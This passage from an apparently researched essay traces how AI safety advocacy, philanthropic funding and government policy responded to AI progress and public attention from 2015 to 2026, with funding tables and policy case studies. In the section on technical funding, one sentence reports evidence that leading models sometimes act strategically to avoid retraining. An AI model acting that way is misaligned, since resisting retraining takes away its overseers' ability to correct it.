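Her examples weaken the claim that such things could never happen. They are less useful for judging the advice she was given, because an issue can be politically unimportant in 2023 and important by 2026, and the critics may have spoken more cautiously than she remembers. Blocking access to a finished model is also much easier than stopping all laboratories from training new ones. The examples also do not show how much of the change campaigners caused, because AI systems improved enormously over the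 same three years.

Some researchers feared that a pause would do harm. Nora Belrose, who works on making language models easier to understand, argued in September 2023 that alignment research needs access to capable models, so a pause would slow safety work too. She also warned that developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and that computing power would keep accumulating, so AI might advance in a dangerous leap when the pause ended. MIRI and PauseAI reply that this is why they want an international agreement with no fixed end date. That answers the objection if governments adopt the whole proposal, but not if a campaign wins only a short pause in one country.

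Researchers who study present harms such as discrimination and surveillance objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from those harms and flattered AI companies by making their products sound all-powerful. A study published in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* tested the first claim on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured individual opinions, so talk of extinction might still distract legislators, whose time is limited.

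Warning that AI will be powerful enough to end the world can also encourage ambitious people to build it. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI because he had made so many people interested in it. This effect was a more serious problem in 2010, when few investors had heard of AGI, than in the spring of 2023, when Microsoft and Google were already spending billions on AI.

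### Attention that advocates create

AI safety advocates created some of the public attention that they responded to in 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement were news stories, so they added to that spring's coverage of AI's dangers. MIRI then gave the improved public discussion as a reason to campaign more, though some of that improvement was the work of other advocates, or of MIRI itself.

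Advocates could not create public attention whenever they liked. Yudkowsky was about as pessimistic in 2022 as in 2023, but few people outside the field noticed what he published in 2022. By the time he wrote for TIME, ChatGPT had made editors interested in AI. The chatbot's publicity seems to have attracted an audience, and the open letters directed part of its attention to extinction.

Two campaigns in 2025 were a better test of what advocates can do, because they did not depend on a new and famous product. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September. MIRI was already working on the book by the end of 2024, so no 2025 release can have prompted it. Five weeks after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists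 broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

The book became a New York Times bestseller, so it reached well beyond the few thousand people who work on AI safety. Its sales don't show that it persuaded readers, because some buyers already agreed with it. MIRI had also asked supporters to order early, which helps a book onto such lists.

More than 100,000 people signed the superintelligence statement, over three times as many as had signed the pause letter. Signing takes only a minute, so the total is weak evidence of what anyone would do next. It is more informative that the signers included not only Hinton and Bengio but also Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, Prince Harry, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. People with very different audiences had decided that they could call for a ban without losing their supporters,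 and few public figures would have called for one three years earlier.

Neither campaign had a clear effect on general opinion. Pew's measure of Americans' concern about AI was almost the same in June 2026 as a year earlier, before the book and the statement. The question may be too broad to detect a change in fears of extinction. But it did show the sharp rise in concern in 2023, when the advocates' letters coincided with the commercial race and millions of people trying a chatbot for the first time.

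## Where the money went before and after ChatGPT

MIRI took up advocacy without a larger budget. Donors as a group eventually spent far more on AI safety than they had before ChatGPT, but the largest increases came in 2025 and 2026. If publicity had directly led donors to give more, most of the growth should have come in 2023.

### Totals since 2015

The sources for the figures below do not all count the same things. The figures up to 2023 are from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a LessWrong post that draws on earlier estimates and funders' public grant databases. It counts work on extreme risks from advanced AI and excludes subjects such as fairness and privacy. The later figures are the funders' own. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post by Coefficient Giving, gives totals for Open Philanthropy, as the organization was called until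 November 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives totals for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

| Year | Donor | Amount ($ million) | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk | 10 | One gift to the Future of Life Institute |
| 2017 | Whole field | about 9 | Estimate by the Centre for Effective Altruism |
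| 2019 | Effective altruist donors | about 40 | Estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, from Open Philanthropy's database |
| 2020 | Whole field | 10 to 50 | Estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord |
| 2021 | Two donors to MIRI | 19.6 | An anonymous gift of 15.6 and one of 4 from Vitalik Buterin |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | about 32 | AI safety grants in its database, February to August |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | about 46 | AI safety grants in its database |
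| 2023 | SFF | about 30 | AI safety grants only |
| 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | about 4.3 | Estimated AI share (two-thirds) of all its grants |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | 168 | Own total for technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2024 | SFF | 41 | Own total for all causes |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | 351 | Same scope as its 2024 total |
| 2025 | SFF | 35 | Own total for all causes |
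| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | over 1,000 | Own forecast for the year, same scope |
| 2026 | SFF | 64 | Own total for all causes |

Open Philanthropy's apparent increase from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024 probably comes largely from the change in definition, because the later figure includes field-building, such as training and career support. SFF's totals cover all causes but are less misleading, since *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* puts AI's share of that year's money at 86 per cent. Even small changes between years can simply reflect the timing of grants. Open Philanthropy often makes multi-year grants, such as $11 million over five years to a Berkeley research centre in 2021, and the compilation counts the whole sum in the first year.

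Estimates for the whole field vary just as much. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That ratio implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, at least twice what Open Philanthropy and SFF together reported for 2024.

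The table also omits the largest gift, a $665 million cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. That is more than all the amounts listed up to 2024 combined. The institute, which published the pause letter in March 2023, therefore had this money before ChatGPT existed.

### Research, governance and communication

Few funders publish how they divide their money between kinds of work. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports technical safety grants of $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If its wider totals include these grants, about $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025 went to security and field-building. Technical research would then have grown from 27 to 45 per cent of the total in one year, although it depends less on a public audience than advocacy does.

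Funding figures for governance are less complete. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field built from a dataset of events, reports that governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, and concludes that governance "exploded after ChatGPT". Those two figures don't show when the increase happened. Open Philanthropy made 14 grants mainly for governance in 2020, so some of the rise came well before ChatGPT.

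Spending on public communication is the hardest to find because funders usually report it under other headings. Coefficient Giving puts media production in the same programme as courses and career coaching. The Future of Life Institute is more explicit. Its 2025 grants totalled $7.08 million, including $1 million to the media company HITRECORD, and a separate programme pays people to make online content about AI's dangers.

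### Whether giving broke with its trend in 2023

Between 2017 and 2019 estimated spending rose from $9 million to $40 million, or about $15.5 million a year. If it had continued to rise at that rate, the total for 2023 in millions of dollars would have been:

40 + 4 × 15.5 = 102

The three funds in the table gave about $80 million that year. This comparison is rough, because other donors would close some of the gap and the early estimates come from different compilers. Still, it shows no sign of a surge in the year after ChatGPT.

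SFF may be an exception. It reports a lifetime total of about $216 million, and its figures for 2023 to 2026 add up to $173 million, which leaves about $43 million for 2019 to 2022. That is an average of about $11 million a year, compared with $33 million in 2023. However, the rise could have begun before 2023, which the average would not show, and one donor supplied most of the money.

New funders also appeared. *Observations on the Funding Landscape of EA and AI Safety* counts five grantmaking bodies launched since the start of 2023. Manifund started that year, as did the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which a former BlackRock portfolio manager set up to make quick grants. A rise in the number of funders would fit the attention hypothesis better than the dollar totals do, but many donors had another reason to rethink their giving that winter.

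### The collapse of FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before ChatGPT's launch. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become a major donor to AI safety through the FTX Future Fund, which opened that February. By August, the fund had awarded about $32 million to AI safety projects. At that pace it would have given more than $60 million in a full year, well above Open Philanthropy's total for AI safety in 2023. Some of the money may never have arrived, and recipients had to return many of the payments made after 11 August.

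The collapse distorts any comparison of 2022 with 2023 in both directions. Losing a large donor lowers the 2023 total, which could conceal new gifts that ChatGPT inspired. Other donors also had reason to replace the lost money, so an increase in their giving can look like a response to ChatGPT when it was a response to the collapse. Open Philanthropy, for example, invited applications from groups that had lost funding from the Future Fund.

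Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, described a further effect. According to Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, the foundation had expected the Future Fund eventually to give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. Its disappearance cut expected future funding for this work by more than half. By default, Open Philanthropy assumes that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of its total funding, F. The value of one more dollar is then:

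value of an extra dollar = k ÷ F

Here k is a constant. If F halves, each extra dollar does twice as much good. By this reasoning, FTX's failure would have justified moving money towards AI safety even without ChatGPT.

Open Philanthropy also had reasons to hold back. Its available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because its main donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, owned a great deal of stock in Facebook's parent company, Meta. Its pause on new commitments for catastrophic risks lasted until early 2023. After FTX collapsed, it raised its standard for such grants because Berger wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some spending in the FTX years.

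### What Open Philanthropy says moved it

Open Philanthropy was already spending more on these risks before ChatGPT. Berger (2023) reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the organization recommended more than $650 million in grants across all causes in 2022, up from about $400 million in 2021, and significantly expanded its work on the long-term future. He explained that these fields had matured enough to use more money well.

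In the autumn of 2022 the foundation decided to reconsider how it divided its money between those fields and global health. In May 2023 Berger attributed the review to the fields' maturity and the fall in assets. When he described its conclusions in March 2024, he also cited the loss of the Future Fund and AI's new prominence. Publicity seems to have strengthened the case for a shift that the foundation was already considering.

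Berger assessed AI's prominence by asking how important, neglected and tractable the problem was. News coverage had made the risks less neglected as a topic, but few other philanthropists were paying for work on them. New legislation, summits and government safety institutes showed that policy work had become more tractable. In his account, public attention had changed what a grant could achieve. Evidence of continued technical progress raised his own estimate of AI's importance, while colleagues who had expected breakthroughs were less surprised.

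Open Philanthropy first responded by hiring people. Berger called the expansion of 2023 "more about staffing than funding" and said that grants for catastrophic risks had not yet increased much. Open Philanthropy advertised new jobs on its catastrophic risks team that September, and its total staff grew from just over 100 to nearly 150 during 2024. On 8 March 2023, six days before GPT-4's release, Holden Karnofsky began a leave of absence to work directly on AI safety. He and his colleagues had been preparing for it for more than a year, so it was probably not a reaction to recent events.

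In 2024 the governance team issued its first open call for proposals, covering six subjects. By then politicians were losing interest. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) cites the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill and the Senate's 2023 forums, which produced no significant law. Berger had not predicted how strongly opponents of regulation would organise. A funder that responds to public attention can still make its grants after that attention has peaked if it needs a year to hire staff and invite applications.

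An analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants found that its technical funding outside evaluation and benchmarking fell in 2024. Berger put the year's technical commitments at roughly $50 million, slightly above the later figure of $46 million. About half of that went to benchmarks that test how well AI systems can carry out tasks on their own. The remaining $25 million or so covered all other technical work, including research on making AI safe.

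Berger concluded that the foundation had spent too slowly and "didn't update fast enough" on how AI progress was changing the returns to technical work. He blamed trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier technical grants. Early in 2025, the foundation offered at least $40 million for technical research in a call for proposals. It also simplified approval so staff could act faster. It ended the year with more than 200 technical grants worth $157 million.

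Growth since then has been much larger. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The head of this grantmaking attributed their shorter timelines to rapid progress, AI systems that write software, AI companies' revenue and daily use of the technology. Another reason for the increase was that new donors might soon arrive, and organisations need time to prepare for their money.

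These reasons favour evidence over publicity as the cause of the growth, but they may not account for all of it. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, almost exactly the same rate as its AI grants. Its giving across all causes grew by more than half that year, and its main donors wanted to give faster. A larger budget would have raised AI spending somewhat even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

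### Why technical money came later

A foundation's leaders can interpret political news, such as a government calling a summit, more easily than research news, because judging whether a new model makes safety experiments more worthwhile requires following the research closely. When models were weak, researchers could mostly just argue about whether an AI would resist retraining. By 2024 they had some evidence that leading models sometimes act strategically to avoid retraining, so they could study the behaviour and test remedies. Better models had made technical grants more valuable, but a foundation that remembered disappointing results had to notice that conditions had changed.

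Political opportunities also expire, which could justify funding governance first. If a legislature will consider AI bills for only a year, a late policy grant loses much of its value, whereas a researcher who starts a year later may have better models to study. This does not justify all of the delay in technical funding, which Berger himself regarded as a mistake.

A simpler explanation may be that Open Philanthropy responded fastest where someone was already in charge, whether the news was political or technical. Luke Muehlhauser had worked on AI governance there since before GPT-3, but the technical programme had no settled leader in 2024. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed it, moved to tracking AI capabilities and planning for short timelines. A search for an experienced outsider failed, and Peter Favaloro took over late in the year. No one was clearly in charge of protecting AI models from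 theft either, and Berger thought the foundation had been too slow there as well, although it had recognised the problem early.

### New donors and company money

By 2026 several other funders were planning to give tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund's figures below are partly its own estimates. They overlap where one funder gives through another, so adding them up would count some money twice.

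| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from its stated plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in hiring material, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | up to 100 | Own plan, covering all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no annual figure | about 100 | Job advertisement |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Own forecast for its first round |
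| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 | Estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the largest new funder, but its funding is also the least certain. It said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes biological and cyber defence as well as model safety. By 1 November it had not published a list of the grants. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, made a firmer commitment in September, promising €50 million over three to seven years for a new AI safety fund.

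Some of the new money comes from familiar donors. SFF's main funding round nearly doubled in 2026, but Tallinn supplied only $34.1 million, about as much as the whole fund had recommended in 2025. Moskovitz, already the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, supplied the other $29 million. Not every fund grew. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. *EA Funds Is Launching the Transformative AI Fund* announced its replacement, which has a new full-time team.

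Established foundations have made smaller grants. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for meetings on AI risk between leading scientists from different countries. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes how one recipient, a research group, planned to use money from several donors to expand its research staff from 15 to more than 30.

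AI companies also pay for safety research, mostly in-house. Four companies' safety teams cost an estimated $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, according to the funding compilation. That figure is the estimated size of the teams multiplied by twice a typical salary, to allow for overheads. Late in 2023, companies started two funds of about $10 million each for outside researchers, one through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and one at OpenAI. The forum's fund now appears to be winding down. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised computing power that it valued at $250 million, over five years, for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents.

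All these totals depend on donors' wealth as well as their beliefs. Cryptocurrency gains paid for the very large gift of 2021, and Meta's falling share price reduced Open Philanthropy's resources in 2022. AI itself could now be the largest source of funds. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, models how much of an estimated $370 billion in philanthropic assets might reach AI safety once donors have sold shares and chosen their causes.

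Policy groups have particular reason to care who funds them. When AI became a political subject in 2023, journalists asked whether Open Philanthropy had too much influence over the debate. Coefficient Giving now argues that policy groups need several donors, including some who share their politics or nationality. It also invests in some AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it said that by default it and its main funding partner would give the shares from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither would profit from the policies their grantees promote.

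## How governments responded to capability and to attention

Ministers may never read the policy proposals that donors pay experts to write, because governments face more problems than they have time for. Political scientists have long studied why some problems get attention while equally important ones wait for years. Their explanations apply directly to what governments did after AlphaGo and ChatGPT.

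### Policy windows, focusing events and the attention cycle

The American political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known explanation in 1984. It builds on a 1972 theory, summarised in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), that organisations contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Kingdon thought that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials notice problems through statistics, reports on existing programmes or sudden events. Specialists work on proposals, often for problems that nobody in power is thinking about. Elections, interest groups and the public mood affect what politicians will accept.

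A policy window opens when all of these briefly favour the same measure. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, making use of one usually takes a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time and resources in linking a favoured proposal to the problem of the moment. The proposal has to exist beforehand, because attention tends to move on before anyone can write a workable law from scratch.

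The theory is popular partly because it is flexible. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied it, and they repeat an earlier complaint that researchers use its vocabulary without agreeing on what the words mean. Researchers can claim after any law passes that a policy window must have been open, so the theory is more informative when they can identify the proposal and its supporters from records made before the window opened.

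Kingdon also observed that problems often need a push from a focusing event, which for him could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland (2018) considers that too broad. His narrower definition covers sudden and relatively rare events that cause harm or reveal possible harm. The harm must fall on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) applies this definition to COVID-19.

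Birkland calls events such as oil spills and school shootings "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which will matter. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States get at least as much attention but seldom change the law, because rival groups offer incompatible explanations and remedies. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that groups often try either to expand an issue after an event or to contain it.

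ChatGPT fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly, since its launch was sudden and widely noticed but did not harm any particular group. It fits Kingdon's looser definition better, because it was a symbol that caught on and legislators could try it themselves. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing in May 2023 by playing a cloned version of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written.

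Technical progress before ChatGPT was more like the early spread of a disease. Experts follow the case numbers for weeks before the public is alarmed, and politicians often do not act on the numbers alone. DeLeo and Taylor's team add that when such figures rise very fast, they can have much the same effect as a sudden disaster. Test scores for AI systems might have that effect too, but only if officials see them and understand what they measure.

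In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs argued that Americans' sense of crisis over domestic problems mostly does not follow real conditions. A problem exists for some time before the public discovers it with alarm and expects a quick solution. People then realise how much a solution would require of them, lose interest, and turn to something else. On this view, concern about AI could fall while AI became more dangerous.

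Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on the American federal government. They recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when it created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade, generally during or just after the peak of public concern. Activity then declined, but in the five areas where the data allowed a comparison, it was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before. Reorganising an agency does not always change policy, so the figure somewhat overstates what survives. Still, when a government sets up an agency during a period of public alarm, the agency's staff and budget remain after the alarm fades.

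### South Korea and China after AlphaGo

AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol gave every government the same technical information. The South Korean government reacted within two days of the match's end on 15 March 2016. On 17 March, President Park Geun-hye met AI experts at what Yonhap's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* called a "hastily-arranged meeting". The government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million) on AI by 2020. It also promised to support a research centre that six large companies, including Samsung and Hyundai, had agreed to join.

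Korean officials and outside observers both connected the plan to the match. According to *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023), Park said the "AlphaGo shock" had taught the country the importance of AI "before it is too late". *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?*, by World Bank staff, described the plan as a response to "soaring public attention".

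The new money was much less than a trillion won. A researcher at the government's science-planning institute, 이 (Lee Dong-wook), in *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a paper on priorities for AI investment, calculated that the state had already budgeted 135.2 billion won for the field in 2016. He projected from that year's spending that the total for 2016 to 2020 would have reached about 744 billion anyway. The extra amount, in billions of won, was therefore:

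1,000 − 744 = 256

That is about a quarter of the headline figure. It depends on a projection, since no government had yet approved budgets for the later years. Still, it casts doubt on the recollection of an economist at Hanyang University, who told the NZ Herald that officials "didn't pay much attention" to AI before the match.

Officials had probably also planned the research centre before the match. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* cites a report in *Nature* that the centre was already being planned and that AlphaGo sped it up. On 14 March, with one game still to play, the science ministry was aiming to open it in the first half of the year, according to ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*. A list of national AI plans by SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute, shows that it opened in October, so the publicity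 seems to have sped up the announcement more than the work.

Almost all of the plan was about competing in AI. Critics had accused the government of falling behind other countries, according to Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea*, and the state agency for technology planning estimated the gap at 2.6 years. South Korea also had a long-established way of closing such gaps. McFaul and colleagues describe how the state had worked with the country's largest companies to direct money into chosen industries since its first five-year plan in 1962. Officials mentioned ethics and lost jobs, and the trade ministry planned a committee on them, but no proposal to prevent severe harm from AI was ready to be funded.

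The plan did not closely match the technical news either. Machine learning, the method behind AlphaGo, received 2.9 billion won of the 2016 budget, while brain science and engineering received 47.6 billion. In August the government added a 768-billion-won AI project. Ministries and companies began competing for the funds, and Lee Dong-wook reports that some relabeled existing projects as AI.

The match had a smaller audience in the West, and no Western government announced anything similar that week. The White House published two AI reports that October and another in December, after months of workshops, but they drew little public notice. According to SPRi's summary, the safety and security of AI systems was one of the seven strategies in the American research plan. South Korea committed more money after a match that many people there watched, and the United States officially stated that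 safety mattered after a quieter process, but neither response was a large shift towards safety.

This comparison supports the view that attention can prompt a government to act, because the evidence was the same on both sides of the Pacific. But South Korea also had a more interventionist state, large electronics companies and a fear of decline, so the audience was not the only difference.

AlphaGo's effect on China's policy is harder to isolate. In July 2017, less than two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in China, the State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The New York Times reported that year that two professors who advised the government had called AlphaGo's earlier defeat of Lee Sedol a kind of Sputnik moment, a reference to the 1957 Soviet satellite that frightened Americans into spending more on science.

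China's planning started earlier than the two professors suggested, though they were well placed to know. In July 2015 AI was already one of the areas in the "Internet Plus" programme for bringing digital technology into industry. A three-year plan for AI under that programme followed in May 2016, two months after the Lee Sedol match and too soon for officials to have started it from scratch. State media did take an interest in the match. According to Fortune, a state-owned newspaper was reporting by the end of March 2016 that a Chinese team planned to challenge AlphaGo. The American reports of October 2016 gave Chinese planners another reason to hurry.

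Public attention probably does not explain the timing of the 2017 plan, because the authorities had banned live coverage of the Ke Jie match. A better guess is that AlphaGo impressed a few officials who already wanted a national programme and helped them enlarge it. Most of the plan concerned research and industry, though it included a passage on ethics, law and safety supervision.

### What governments did in 2023

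Governments acted far more widely after ChatGPT, and this time some of their measures addressed severe harm.

| Date in 2023 | Action | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Britain commits £100 million to a taskforce on large AI models | Government spending |
| 16 May | Sam Altman of OpenAI testifies to a US Senate subcommittee | None |
| 21 July | Seven companies make safety commitments at the White House | Voluntary |
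| 13 September | The first of nine private Senate "Insight Forums" | None |
| 30 October | President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI | Binding, but a later president could revoke it |
| 1–2 November | Britain hosts an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park | Political declaration |
| 8 December | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | Binding law |

Britain's taskforce began with broader aims than safety. The government had mentioned it in a foreign and security policy paper on 13 March, the day before GPT-4's release, and in April ministers spoke of both building national capability and safety. Safety became more prominent after they chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce in June. He had written in the Financial Times in April that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI".

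Hogarth could recruit quickly because there were already specialists in AI safety. His advisers included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whose non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour before its release. The taskforce partnered with that group's testing team and the Center for AI Safety. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. In 2015, such an institute would have had few specialists to hire and hardly any tests to run.

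Altman told US senators in May that a new agency should license the most capable models and that outside experts should audit them. Critics suspected OpenAI of wanting rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. In July the same subcommittee heard Dario Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, all of whom had worked on or argued about AI safety for years. Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system in September.

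Chuck Schumer's private forums brought together executives, critics and campaigners to inform senators before anyone wrote a bill. A group of four senators published its conclusions in May 2024, a year after the burst of alarm. The group's firmest recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research and development. Congress had a problem to address and a receptive mood, but no proposal that enough members supported, which is how Kingdon's "policy window" can close before a law is passed.

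The White House moved faster by asking for less. The companies agreed to test models before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks. OpenAI and Anthropic already did some of this, and the testing promise covered only models more powerful than those already available, so the companies had to change little. The agreement did let officials expect others to do what a few laboratories already did.

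Biden's executive order went further by requiring companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold above any public model of the time, and to report the results of safety tests. The reporting rule used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950. The order also relied on a framework for managing AI risks that Congress had mandated almost two years before ChatGPT's launch.

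Several of the people involved came from the policy network that Open Philanthropy had funded. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, had worked at CSET. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation then led by CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, had helped to draft the order. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Critics saw this as undue influence by a single donor. The network's role is also the closest parallel in 2023 to that of the nuclear experts of 1991, who had a report ready when senators wanted one.

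Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the work, told the Associated Press that Biden was impressed after seeing fake pictures of himself and his dog and hearing a cloned voice. Biden had also watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI is the villain, and Reed said the film gave the president more to worry about. Yudkowsky's 2017 suggestion that a Hollywood film might set off the alarm was therefore close to right, though work on the order was under way before Biden saw the film.

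Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the Bletchley summit in June, about a week after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and two weeks after he had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They committed to very little, but they supported a scientific report on AI risks, with Bengio as chair. Companies also published their safety policies. Some of these were based on an idea that Christiano's organisation had been developing, in which a company tightens its precautions as its models become more capable.

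The EU is the clearest case of governments acting on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it included rules for particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, but none for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute and others called this a gap. National governments began to fill it in 2022, and on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's launch, they adopted a joint position that covered general-purpose AI. They cannot have drafted it in six days, so officials must have been responding to earlier models and the arguments about them, with almost no public pressure.

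ChatGPT then made this obscure part of the law its most disputed, as publicity strengthened both the case for strict rules and the opposition to them. The European Parliament added duties for the makers of large models in June 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy asked for self-regulation instead, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral. The final text requires documentation from nearly all makers of general-purpose models. Makers of the most capable models must also test them, report incidents and keep them secure. A model is presumed to belong to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

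### How interest in safety fell

The first large defeat was that of SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and the Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and they could have been sued if the models caused a disaster. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed the bill. Musk supported it, and after amendments Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

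The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered models according to their size and cost, when a small model used in a hospital or power grid could be more dangerous, and that it might give the public false confidence. Supporters replied that only the largest models were likely to have the abilities they feared most. Newsom was still willing to regulate AI, having signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the preceding month, including some on faked images. He rejected a costly rule about a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, much as Downs would have predicted.

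Seventeen days before Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It was the first model the company had rated a medium risk for help with biological and chemical weapons. If capability evidence directly determined what governments did, the release should have made the bill more likely to become law.

US policy changed because voters replaced the politicians whom safety advocates had spent two years persuading. Donald Trump's party had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later, a new order made American dominance in AI the aim of policy. A drop in public concern explains little of this, because concern in Pew's polls was almost as high in 2024 as in 2023.

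On the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable reasoning model that was close to the best American ones. Within a week it had caused a stock market panic, and a prominent American investor had called it AI's Sputnik moment. The release was evidence of capability that also drew huge public attention, and most politicians concluded that their own countries should move faster, as South Korean politicians had in 2016.

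Governments met in Paris three weeks later for what France had named the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told them that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". France's president announced €109 billion of investment in AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, which Britain thought too vague on governance and security. Days afterwards, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the United States also dropped "safety" from the name of its own AI Safety Institute.

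Both institutes nevertheless kept testing models, as Peters and Hogwood's findings would suggest. The EU's law remained in force despite the change of mood, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Congress was still hearing from far more witnesses on AI than before ChatGPT. But legislators had become less willing to restrict companies in order to prevent a catastrophe.

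Congress still passed no general law on AI safety, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. That September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a milder successor that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The failed 2024 campaign for SB 1047 had left a draft bill, Newsom's promise to return to the subject, and an expert group he set up when he vetoed the bill. The new law drew on that group's recommendations. New York adopted a similar law in December, days after Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws in court.

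### Government action in 2026

Some government measures in 2026 carried out earlier decisions or used existing powers. Before any of that year's systems existed, negotiators of the EU's AI Act had set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine makers of general-purpose models. The White House used existing export control powers against Claude Fable. As with the Defense Production Act in 2023, officials in a hurry used a law written for another purpose.

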